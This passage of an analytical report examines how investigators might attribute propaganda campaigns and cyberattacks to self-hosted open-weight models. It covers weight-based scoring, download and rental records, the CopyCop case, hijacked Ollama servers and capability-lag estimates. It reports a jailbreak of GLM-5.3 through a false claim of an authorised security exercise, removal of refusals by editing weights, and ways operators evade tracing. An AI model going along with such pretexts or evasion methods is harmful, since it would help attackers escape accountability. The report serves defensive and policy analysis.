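If the seized model wrote the text, $\Lambda$ should tend to be positive. Suppose a private fine-tune gives its own writing a natural log-probability that averages 0.02 per token higher than the base model's. For a 50-token comment, $\Lambda$ is then 1, so the comment is about 2.7 times as probable under the seized model as under the base, which is weak evidence. For forty such comments, $\Lambda$ is 40 and the ratio is over 10¹⁷.

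That huge number comes from comparing only two possible sources. The real author might be a person or a third model, such as another fine-tune with similar training. Investigators therefore need to know how high $\Lambda$ is for text that the seized model did not write, including human posts on the same subject and output from other versions of Qwen. Having the weights makes this easier because investigators can generate as many samples from the seized model as they like. *Zero-Shot Statistical Tests for LLM-Generated Text Detection using Finite Sample Concentration Inequalities* (Radvand, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2025) develops statistical tests for the related problem of distinguishing text by an institution's in-house model from text by outside models.

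The comparison fails if the operator never modified the model, because the seized weights and the public ones then give every text the same probability, so $\Lambda$ is zero whoever wrote it. Light fine-tuning helps only a little because, as Modarres and colleagues found, it may barely change how a model writes.

A high score can also implicate an innocent person. Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probability to the texts it trained on, whoever wrote them. If a researcher collected the campaign's posts and trained a model to recognise or imitate them, that model would also give them very high scores. Police would need to find out whether the posts were in the training data, and when the training took place.

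Missing information weakens the calculation further. The probability of a reply depends on the prompt, which the investigator may not have, and somebody may have edited or translated the text before posting it. The operator may also have trained the model further since the campaign. If the disk holds the prompt, the sampling settings and the random seed, police could try to generate the post again, and an exact reproduction of a long text would be very strong evidence. But few people keep all of these, and small numerical differences between computers can change one word and then everything after it. Saved prompts and drafts on the disk would probably settle the question without any analysis of the weights.

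When scoring cannot connect the text to the seized copy, investigators can show only that the seized copy and the model that wrote the text share a base model, and a popular base model narrows the search very little. Suppose investigators could tell that a campaign's posts came from some version of Qwen, and suppose 30% of people who self-host models use Qwen. An innocent suspect would then have a 30% chance of owning a matching model, so a match would raise the odds of guilt by a factor of at most 3.3. A rare base model would be better evidence, but an operator can choose a common one, or one from a country that investigators already suspect.

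Proving a model's ancestry requires having the suspect model, or at least being able to query it. Finding the machine it runs on is a separate investigation. An operator can delete the weights in seconds when a campaign ends and, if the base model was public, download it again for the next campaign.

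## The view that investigators can follow downloads, rented computers and servers

Investigators traced anonymous websites and break-ins long before anyone used language models for them, mainly by following servers and payments and finding careless mistakes. On this view, the same methods still work when the text comes from a self-hosted model. The operator has to get the weights, find a machine that can run them and publish the results somewhere. Each step can leave a record, even if the model's writing style is unrecognisable.

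### What a download site can know

Most people who self-host a model download it from Hugging Face, which receives the time and IP address of every request. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* describes a paid service that exports data on these requests to organisations that publish models. Each line covers one request and gives the model, the time, the country, the region or city, and the software used. It also contains a hash of the person's user ID if they were logged in, and otherwise of their IP address.

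The publisher cannot read a name from the hash, but Hugging Face might be able to check a suspect against it. It would put the suspect's user ID or address through the same formula and look for the resulting hash in the log. This would work only if investigators already had a suspect and the company had kept the log and any secret key that the formula uses.

The evidence on what Hugging Face keeps for itself is mixed. In *Analytics for model downloads*, an undated thread on the company's forum, James asked who was using a published model. An apparent employee replied that, for privacy reasons, the company did not log which user downloaded which model. The newer export suggests that it can now record something close to this, at least for publishers who pay. Hugging Face's *Download Analytics* describes a separate record of how much data each account has downloaded. The underlying data, which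 the company keeps for 90 days, doesn't show which models the account downloaded. ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms, finds no retention period for IP addresses in Hugging Face's privacy policy.

Even a complete log would often be too long to help. Suppose a popular Qwen model has a million downloads, and investigators believe that the operator is in France, which accounts for 3% of them. That leaves 30,000 entries. If the operator used an obscure fine-tune with 300 downloads, the same 3% share leaves nine. Some entries will be repeats, since Hugging Face doesn't merge downloads by the same user, and others will come from automated systems. Investigators also have to know which model to ask about, and they often can't tell from the campaign's text.

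Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, announced on 3 September that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. He said the platform had more than 18 million users and more than 3 million models, and promised to keep it open to every model builder. The sale is not complete. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, describes a Justice Department inquiry into whether the sale would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that the companies still expected to finish in the first half of 2027.

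The inquiry concerns competition, but the purchase could also affect who holds the download records. According to ConductAtlas, Hugging Face's privacy policy lets it share personal information with companies that join its corporate group through a merger or sale. Nvidia could then hold information about who downloads models, as well as its own sales records for the chips that run them. Neither company has proposed combining these records to trace anyone.

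### Copies from elsewhere

An operator can avoid Hugging Face's records by getting the weights from somebody else. Alibaba runs a large download site called ModelScope. Ollama, the program PromptLock used, has its own library of models. An investigator outside China who wanted ModelScope's records would need help from a Chinese company and probably from the Chinese government.

Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the company counts downloads on its own servers as it delivers the files, so it can't track copies that people pass on. Meta's first LLaMA model spread in 2023 through BitTorrent, a system in which users fetch pieces of a file from one another. Each participant can see the others' IP addresses, so an investigator who joins while the sharing is under way can list them. Afterwards there is usually no central log to request. Copying a model to a portable drive leaves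 no network record.

Some developers, including Meta, ask people to log in and accept terms before downloading certain models. This ties the first download to an account, but volunteers often repost modified versions without the same check. An operator who wants a model with its safety training removed will probably get it from one of these volunteers.

### Which models need rented hardware

Running a model requires enough memory to hold its weights, and the amount is easy to work out:

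$$\text{memory in bytes} = \frac{\text{number of parameters} \times \text{bits per parameter}}{8}$$

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and was by far the largest open-weight model when it appeared in July, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Quantized to 4 bits, its weights take up 1.4 terabytes. One widely used type of accelerator, the specialised chip that runs large models, has up to 141 gigabytes of memory, so at least ten are needed to hold the weights. Ten would leave only 10 gigabytes for everything else, including the model's working record of the text so far. These chips usually come in servers of eight, so a practical setup would be two servers.

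| Model | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | Smallest hardware for the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion parameters | 5.6 TB | 1.4 TB | Ten 141 GB accelerators |
| A model with 27 billion parameters | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | One consumer graphics card |
| A model with 8 billion parameters | 16 GB | 4 GB | A good laptop |

Common 4-bit formats use slightly more than 4 bits per parameter, so the real figures are somewhat higher. The 27-billion-parameter model still fits comfortably on a 24-gigabyte gaming graphics card.

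Two servers of this kind cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A government or large company can buy them and leave only a sales record, but a small group that wants to run Kimi K3 at a useful speed will probably have to rent. The rental company then knows the customer's account, the payment, the times of use and the IP addresses they connected from. It may keep invoices for years because of tax law but delete its connection logs much sooner.

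A rental record can also link a download to a customer. Suppose Hugging Face's log shows that somebody downloaded Kimi K3 at 14:00 from an IP address belonging to a cloud company. Hugging Face doesn't know who was using that address, but the cloud company can name the customer if it still has the assignment log. Many other customers will have downloaded the model for ordinary reasons, so the match is useful mainly when investigators already know roughly when and where the operation ran.

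Propaganda operators have the least need to rent computers. Writing a thousand 50-token comments a day takes only about 0.6 tokens per second if the machine runs around the clock. An operator could therefore run a very large model from a server's ordinary memory, which is slower but cheaper than accelerator memory. A small model on a graphics card would finish the day's work in minutes. An AI system that breaks into networks makes many decisions in sequence and needs more speed, so its operator is more likely to leave rental records.

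### Whether the rental company knows its customer

A rental record identifies an operator only if the customer gave a real name or paid in a traceable way. Banks have to verify who their customers are, so a card payment can lead to a person even if the cloud company never asked for identification. If the card was stolen, the payment leads to the card's owner instead. Some companies accept cryptocurrency, and some resell capacity from larger providers, which may know only the reseller.

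The US government has tried to close this gap but has not finished. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make US cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities. The department proposed a rule three years later. It would have required companies to collect each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, and to keep them for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. Companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

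The reporting duty rested on an order by President Biden, which Trump revoked in January 2025. It would have missed most self-hosting anyway, because it applied to training a model and not to running a finished one. The identity checks didn't depend on that order, but the department entered 2026 without a final rule. They would have been more useful for attribution because they covered ordinary rentals.

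The European Union has no general rule that makes cloud companies verify who rents a machine. Its 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS2, does require companies that register internet domains to collect and verify the holder's name and contact details, and to answer legitimate requests for the data within 72 hours. This helps investigators trace a website, but not the computer used to generate the articles.

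China's cybersecurity law goes further by requiring people to give their real identities to get internet access or register a domain, and Chinese cloud companies routinely check an identity document or business licence. The Chinese authorities can obtain these records but may not want to share them if the operation serves Chinese interests.

Identity checks would also create a market for people willing to rent computers in their own names for others. Investigators would still have someone to question, as detectives do when they trace a gun to its first buyer.

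### The evidence that identified CopyCop

The best-documented influence operation that uses a self-hosted model is CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news websites. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counts more than 300 sites that CopyCop set up in the first nine months of 2025. The security company concludes that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs them with support from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and from the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation.

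Much of the new evidence came from the way the operators set up their servers:

1. On 29 January 2025, somebody registered 35 websites aimed at American readers. Most used Cloudflare, a service that hides a site's real server, but Recorded Future found that they were almost certainly on one rented server.
2. The same server hosted part of a fake fact-checking organisation called Truefact.
3. Truefact's German site was on a different server, in Russia, which also hosted older CopyCop sites and almost certainly several of Dougan's personal projects.
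4. In March, an address belonging to one of those projects, darkpulsar.ai, displayed a login page for Open WebUI, a program that lets people chat with a self-hosted model through a browser.

None of this required reading the articles for signs of a particular model. Some of the evidence even came from the operators' efforts to hide themselves. Recorded Future found at least 43 throwaway email addresses that the operators had used to register groups of French sites, and a reused address links the sites registered with it.

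Sharing a server is weak evidence by itself, because hosting companies often put hundreds of unrelated customers at one address. The case is stronger here because the sites also had matching registration dates, copied designs and articles shared across several sites. Recorded Future could also compare them with sites it already knew. Recorded Future (2024) had linked CopyCop to Russia partly because some of the network's servers were there. It credits researchers at Clemson University with finding the network first.

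Dougan supplied other evidence himself. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, he said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune Western models on, and mentioned an "uncensored" version of Llama. He later told a French television crew that he ran his own models, and the footage showed a script that called Ollama.

The text was much less informative. Some articles still contained remarks by the model, including an offer to rewrite a story using its knowledge up to January 2023. These remarks showed that an AI had written the articles and that nobody had checked them. To identify the model, Recorded Future combined that date with Dougan's comments and looked for popular uncensored versions of Llama. It settled on two candidates with 8 billion parameters, dolphin-2.9-llama3-8b and Llama-3-8B-Lexi-Uncensored.

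That identification is a reasonable guess, but the base model Recorded Future proposed has a cutoff of March 2023, not January, and models often misstate their own cutoff dates. The report also calls the base Llama 3 in some places and Llama 3.1 in others. A model's popularity is weak evidence that a particular operator chose it, especially one who talked about training his own version. The uncertainty did little to weaken the case against Dougan, because none of the links between the servers depended on identifying the model.

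Server records could show that the sites belonged together, but linking them to the GRU, a military agency, required other evidence. For the claim that the GRU paid for the model's servers, Recorded Future cites the US Treasury and The Washington Post, whose 2024 account drew on Russian documents that a European intelligence service had obtained.

### Using a stranger's server

An operator can also run prompts on somebody else's computer without permission. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on. Changing one setting opens it to the internet, and people who do this to reach their model from another room or office may not realise that anyone else can use it.

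*Silent Brothers*, a January 2026 report by SentinelOne, describes a search for open Ollama servers. Over 293 days, SentinelOne and the internet-scanning company Censys found 175,108 of them in 130 countries. Of these, 36% appeared in the scans only once, while the 13% that appeared more than 100 times accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. About 23,000 formed a persistent core.

Someone who finds such a server can ask which models it has and start sending prompts. The owner pays for the electricity, and the user has no account, no bill and no provider watching for abuse. People are already looking for these servers. ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* (2026) reports that decoy AI servers set up by the security company GreyNoise recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. Analysts thought most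 of the activity was reconnaissance. HackingPassion, a security blog, describes a marketplace that sells access to hijacked AI servers at 40% to 60% below normal prices and accepts cryptocurrency. The scans and decoys do not show how many influence operations or break-ins have used such servers.

Hijacking can lead investigators to the wrong person. Suppose malware on a company's network sends its prompts to an open Ollama server. The company's records show the server's address, which the internet provider traces to a retired teacher with a gaming computer. Police seize the computer and find the model that the malware requested. A lineage test would correctly identify the model, which would make the teacher look more guilty.

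Such a coincidence is quite likely because people choose such similar models and formats. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the three most common families in the SentinelOne survey by every count the researchers used, and 48% of the servers used the same 4-bit format. An attacker who wanted an ordinary model could choose from thousands of servers with innocent owners.

The server may contain evidence that clears its owner. Ollama's log normally lists the time and source address of each request, though not the prompt. If the teacher's log is full of requests from abroad, investigators can trace those addresses. They may lead to a VPN or another hijacked machine, and if nobody kept a log there, investigators can't trace the requests any further.

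SentinelOne warns that home connections could also disguise an attacker's traffic, because websites trust them more than data-centre connections. It found that 48% of the servers advertised "tool calling", the ability to trigger actions in other software, but that label shows only what a model supports, not whether the server has any tools attached. An attacker who only generates text on a hijacked server still has to post it from somewhere else.

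The survey could not classify the network type of 16% to 19% of the servers, depending on the method, and SentinelOne describes nearly a fifth of this infrastructure as anonymous. That description probably overstates the difficulty for police. A researcher can't identify a server's owner when the label is missing from a scanning database, but the company that assigned the address may still know who its customer was.

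### The accounts that publish the text

Social media platforms also keep records of when each account was created, which email address or telephone number it used and where its users logged in from. If twenty accounts praising the same think tank all log in from one address within an hour, the platform has good reason to connect them, regardless of whether a person or a machine wrote the comments or which model was involved.

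Operators can, at some expense, give each account its own telephone number and internet connection, or they can spread the work among people who have real accounts. Unless the platform gives them more data, outside researchers see only the public posts and have to rely on timing, repeated wording and shared links. How long the platform keeps its private records depends on its policies and any applicable law.

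### What remains on a seized computer

Once police have the right machine, self-hosting can leave them better evidence than a hosted model would have. In *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) tested three popular programs: Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp, the engine the other two rely on. He installed and used them on clean Windows and Linux systems, then examined the disks and memory. He recovered prompts that the software had saved as plain text, along with logs of which models had run.

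The programs leave this evidence in different places. Ollama keeps its models and logs in a standard folder under the user's name, and LM Studio does the same with its models and conversations. Llama.cpp has no fixed location and leaves files wherever the user put the program, so an examiner who checks only the usual folders can miss them. Model files are large and have a recognisable format, which makes them hard to overlook in a full search.

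If replies saved on a computer match a campaign's posts, investigators can connect that computer to the campaign without testing the model's weights. *LangurTrace* (Jeong, Lee and Park, 2025) divides applications for self-hosted models into the part that runs the model, the part that the user sees, and products that combine the two. The parts may be on different machines, so police who seize only the server might find the model but not the chat history, which could be on a laptop elsewhere. Across the applications they examined, Jeong and colleagues found chat records, uploaded files, model-generated files and histories of the user's settings.

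These records last until somebody deletes them or the disk reuses the space, which could take hours or years. A program that calls a model directly may never save the prompts.

Murtuza assumed that investigators had full legal access and that the suspect had not encrypted the disk, shredded files or run the system from a removable drive. He also excluded servers and cloud computers. Those assumptions suit the case of a careless employee who feeds company secrets to a model at work, but not that of a network like CopyCop, which ran its models on servers. Encryption also no longer indicates special expertise, because many new laptops switch it on automatically. Police who arrive while an encrypted machine is running may still recover prompts from its memory, but switching the machine off can erase them.

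### Getting access to the records

The known cases favour this view over output-based attribution. Server records, public statements and intelligence documents led to Dougan, while the articles yielded two guesses about which model wrote them. In the July break-in at Hugging Face, a server name and an outside storage account tied the intruder to OpenAI. But both cases became public because somebody found the evidence. A careful operator with one computer, no websites and a few well-separated accounts would not appear among successful investigations, so nobody can calculate a success rate from them.

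Most of these records also help only after an investigator has something to search for. Recorded Future could start with websites that others had already exposed. A cloud company can search its records for an address or a payment, but not for the author of an anonymous comment. Text can still help at this stage, because repeated wording or leftover remarks from a model can show that several sites belong together and give investigators their first addresses to check.

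Investigators then need legal authority, often quickly and in several countries. Researchers can inspect domain registrations and public web pages without permission, which lets private companies publish reports like the one on CopyCop. Getting payment records, private account data or disks generally requires a court order or the owner's consent. A formal request to another country can take many months, longer than the 90 days that Hugging Face keeps its bandwidth data.

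The Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, lets one member ask another to have a company preserve specified data so that it isn't deleted while the formal request goes through. This helps if the data still exists and both countries are members. Russia and China are not, so an investigator who traces a campaign to a server in Moscow may be unable to get any further records.

Identifying the operator may not end the operation. Researchers had publicly linked Dougan to CopyCop by May 2024, and the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the Center for Geopolitical Expertise at the end of that year. The network's largest expansion came in the following nine months.

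## The view that the capability gap keeps attribution useful

A careful operator who self-hosts can leave few records with download sites or cloud companies. Some people accept this but argue that it matters less than it seems, because the most dangerous operations need abilities that only closed models have. Operators who want those abilities have to use a company's service, which leaves logs with the provider. On this view, self-hosting would hide propaganda and petty fraud, but not the operations that governments most want to trace.

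The argument holds for any given ability only until an open-weight model has that ability too. Open-weight models do catch up, so the argument's usefulness depends on the capability lag.

### Measuring the lag

Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights on date $D$, and the model scores $S$ on some index of ability. If $T(S)$ is the date on which a closed model first scored $S$ or higher, then

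$$\text{lag} = D - T(S)$$

A website by yaroslavvb (2026), *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applies this formula to an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level in early March, so the lag was 3.4 months. By June the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The lag measures how much earlier a closed model reached GLM-5.2's score, not how long open models would take to reach 60.

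The measured lag also grows until someone releases a better open model. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, it matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that by 3 December, with Kimi K3.1 Pro still the best open model, the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest open-weight model from a US company, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December.

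### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. *Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average* (Emberson 2025) and *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson 2026) use these scores to compare open and closed models. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry 2026) uses a version of the score limited to cybersecurity. Two government bodies run their own tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI 2026), and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk 2026) summarises a later CAISI assessment of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

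| Estimate | Date | Abilities tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emberson | October 2025 | General | About 3 months on average |
| CAISI, for DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | General | About 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | General | About 4 months on average |
| UK AISI, for two models | July 2026 | Cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, for GLM-5.3, in Vonk | September 2026 | Cyberattacks | About 4 months |
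| Lee and Barry, for GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, for Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | General | 64 days at release |

The measured gap depends heavily on the test. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind on the index that yaroslavvb used, but about 8 months behind according to CAISI. On short cybersecurity tasks, UK AISI found it comparable to a closed model released 5 months earlier. On a longer test, a simulated attack on a company's network, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was 7 months older and not the best closed model of its time.

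Such differences arise partly because developers can prepare for public tests. The questions may end up in a model's training data, or a developer may train the model on similar ones. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks put the lag at 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Some of the longer lag may be an artefact. Testers who want to keep their questions private often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty setup can lower the scores.

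Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, assumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading US laboratories do, because they want to appear close behind. They can also buy training tasks cheaply after the US laboratories have paid high prices for them. But he calls their models strong and rejects the idea that their progress comes only from training for the tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue against comparing models from different years on one fixed set of tests, because each test reflects the concerns of its time.

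The methods also count different things. Suppose one closed model scores 100 in January and another scores 120 in March. In June an open model scores 120, and no earlier open model had passed 90. The formula above gives a lag of three months, from March to June. But for five months, from January to June, only closed models could score at least 100. The comparison of 17 benchmarks counted every level that an open model passed, which is one reason its figures are high. Counting every level is also better for judging attribution, because a particular misuse may need only a score of 100.

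Measuring the lag up to the date of the comparison, rather than the open model's release, can add a month or two. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, write that Epoch AI's finding on cyber abilities compares the best open model "today", in October, with closed models from 6 to 7 months before. Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights in late August. Measuring to that release gives a lag of about 4.5 to 5.5 months, much closer to CAISI's figure.

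A single model's score is also uncertain. In the data behind Edwards and Emberson's estimate, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, with a plausible range of 148.4 to 159.3. On its own, that range is compatible with a lag of eight months or no lag. Averages over several models are more reliable, but bias in the tests can still affect them.

### Closed models that nobody outside can use

Most published estimates measure the lag from a closed model's public release, but laboratories have usually had the model for some time by then. Tech Jack Solutions' *What Epoch AI's 4-Month Capability Gap Means* reports Epoch AI's caution that the true lag may be longer than four months because companies keep their most advanced models out of the comparison. If a laboratory uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and an open model matches it four months after release, the published lag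 is four months but the real lag is seven.

Outsiders can't yet use the model during those extra months, so investigators get no additional customer logs. If an operation shows an ability that no public model has, the suspects are the developer, its approved partners, someone who stole the weights, or another laboratory or government with an equally capable private model. That list is short, but one of the suspects may hold the best records, as happened in the Hugging Face break-in.

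### How GLM-5.3 compared with Claude Mythos Preview

An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to attack it. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an unusual ability to write exploits. Anthropic withheld it from general release, as Chmura (2026) recounts in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic worried most about the model's combined ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and then join those blocks into a complete attack.

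The leading open-weight models were still well short of this in July. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The best closed models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had trained it specifically to find security flaws and at first gave access only to selected security partners. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation with those partners.

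On 29 September, Anthropic published its own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), which concludes that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is good at building complete exploits without human help. Vonk reports that in 410 attempts on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit 50 times and Mythos Preview 56 times. If the attempts were independent, chance alone would produce a difference that large about half the time. On 100 tasks involving other software, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded.

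CAISI's results look less favourable to GLM-5.3. It scored 61.1% on ExploitBench, where the best US result was 100%, and 9.4% on a related test, ExploitGym, where the best US result was 44.4%. Vonk explains that CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave credit for partial progress, whereas Anthropic counted only complete exploits. CAISI also compared GLM-5.3 with the best US result rather than with Mythos Preview, and an open model can match a closed model from April while trailing those available in September.

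Anthropic has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells closed models and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. But others have found the model unusually capable too. CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations so far. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that in tests by the security company Irregular, the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open model.

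Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% of simulated tests by telling the model that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise, and in 100% by editing its weights to remove its tendency to refuse. The edit cost Anthropic about $4,400 in computing, and the company thinks an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. Other people had put modified versions of the model online within days of its release.

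The same tricks failed against Claude. CAISI and UK AISI switch off closed models' safeguards when they test them, so the scores measure what those models can do, not what an ordinary customer can get them to do. An attacker whom Claude refuses may therefore first get the ability from an open model. In that case, the company's control over its service has prevented an attack through Claude, which is valuable, but its logs contain no attack to help attribute.

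### A sufficient model instead of the best one

The main weakness of the argument is that an operator doesn't need the best model, only one that is good enough for the job. Let $c$ be the level of ability that a particular misuse requires. The period in which operators have to use a closed model for it is

$$W(c) = T_{\text{open}}(c) - T_{\text{closed}}(c)$$

where each $T$ is the date on which a model of that kind first reached $c$. After $T_{\text{open}}(c)$, further progress by closed models makes no difference to this misuse. The best closed model could be years ahead and the operator could still self-host.

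That date has passed for much of the misuse discussed so far. Recorded Future's two candidates for CopyCop's model had only 8 billion parameters, and PromptLock used gpt-oss-20b, which was far from the best model available in 2025.

Attacks on weakly defended networks may have passed the same point in July. UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which they estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models, but it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. That success rate may be enough for an operator who can try many targets. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, attacking ten similar networks would give the operator a 65% chance of breaking into at least one. Real networks would be harder, because the simulated one had no defenders and no penalty for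 setting off alarms.

An attacker can also make the model's job easier by giving it published security fixes, which show where the flaws are so that the model doesn't have to find them. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users. The model built working exploits for six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each, and all of them needed only one click from the victim. Firefox has more than 200 million users, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

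Price may lead operators to switch before they have to. UK AISI estimates that one long run of its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. These estimates use the developers' advertised prices for hosted use, so they don't include the cost of buying or renting hardware.

### A timeline for one ability

The ability to build complete browser exploits has recently gone through most of these stages. The dates below are based on GLM-5.3 being roughly equal to Mythos Preview, which fits Anthropic's results better than CAISI's.

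| Date | What happened | Where an operator could use the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Models rarely built such exploits | Nowhere reliably |
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic announced Mythos Preview | Inside Anthropic or as an approved partner |
| 14 August 2026 | Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 for selected partners | Also through Z.ai's controlled programme |
| About 28 August 2026 | Z.ai published the weights | On any sufficiently powerful server |
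| By about April 2027, if an earlier trend continues | A small open model catches up | On a consumer graphics card |

Open-weight models gained this ability about 143 days after closed models did. Provider logs were most useful during that lag, because an attack that clearly needed such a model could have come from very few places. Afterwards, anyone able to rent a server could have launched the same attack.

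Even during those months, investigators would have needed to show that the attack required such a model. Human experts write browser exploits too, so finding one does not prove that an AI built it. A large number of new exploits in a short time would be better evidence. Investigators would also have needed to date the attack. If a company discovered an intrusion in December that could have begun in either June or September, the absence of an open alternative in June would prove little.

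The last row of the table relies on an older finding. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an August 2025 analysis by Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson, who found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models' performance within a year. If exploit writing follows that pattern, an operator could run a model with Mythos Preview's ability at home by about April 2027.

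This is a rough guide, because the finding concerned general performance and predates the recent jump in cyber abilities. Long attacks may also be harder for small models than exam questions are. GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware. Its smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack in eight hours of computing with 20 minutes of a researcher's attention. But Flash has 320 billion parameters, so its weights would fill almost seven 24-gigabyte gaming cards even when quantized to 4 bits.

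Until a small enough model catches up, many operators who want the ability will have to rent a machine, so investigators may still get a lead from rental records.

It is hard to check the timeline against real attacks. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that Lambert observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by 6 October, and took this as a reason to doubt calls for banning open models. But the lack of attribution is weak evidence that no such attack had taken place, because the victim of an attack using a self-hosted GLM-5.3 would probably have only the code and commands and no way to identify the model. Lambert (2026) reconsidered his position in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, after a run of critical vulnerability disclosures later that month that some people called "Black October". The disclosures did not settle the question either, because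 a list of flaws does not show which models found them.

### Whether defenders can use the delay

Supporters of the argument can reply that a lag of a few months is useful even if open-weight models always catch up. UK AISI describes the lag as time to prepare, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Anthropic used the months after April this way. Fasano and colleagues report that its approved partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

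This could also extend the period in which attackers need closed models. If defenders fix everything that a model from April can find, an open model with the same ability will find much less in August, and attackers will need a better one. In the earlier notation, the required level $c$ rises. There is no equivalent fix for propaganda that would stop readers from believing a well-written comment.

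Finding a flaw, however, does not protect users until they install the fix. The Firefox exploits show that attackers can use this delay, and that each published fix can help them. Defenders also have less time than before. UK AISI found that open models released between January and September 2025 lagged by 6 to 10 months in cyber capability, while those it tested in 2026 lagged by 4 to 7 months. It warns that the earlier pattern does not predict how soon open models will match the jump in April.

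Defenders also benefit from open models. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more, and his company used GLM-5.2 to analyse its own break-in. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic named Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. Both are talking about how many attacks succeed. Good preparation may reduce the number of break-ins at a hospital, but it will not help the hospital find out whose self-hosted model was used in one that succeeds.

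## What international agreements lose when attribution fails

A government that accuses another of breaking an AI agreement has to show what happened and who was responsible. A model's output matters a great deal to some accusations and hardly at all to others, depending on what the states promised.

### What counts as a breach

| Commitment | What a breach looks like | Where the proof comes from | Need for outputs |
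|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the size of training runs | A run above the agreed size | Chips, data centres, electricity use, staff | Very low |
| Avoid certain uses, such as covert influence or attacks on infrastructure | A campaign or break-in that the state ordered | Servers, payments, intelligence, the outputs themselves | Often high |
| Police one's own territory | A known operation that the state leaves alone | The location of a server, requests and replies | Low |
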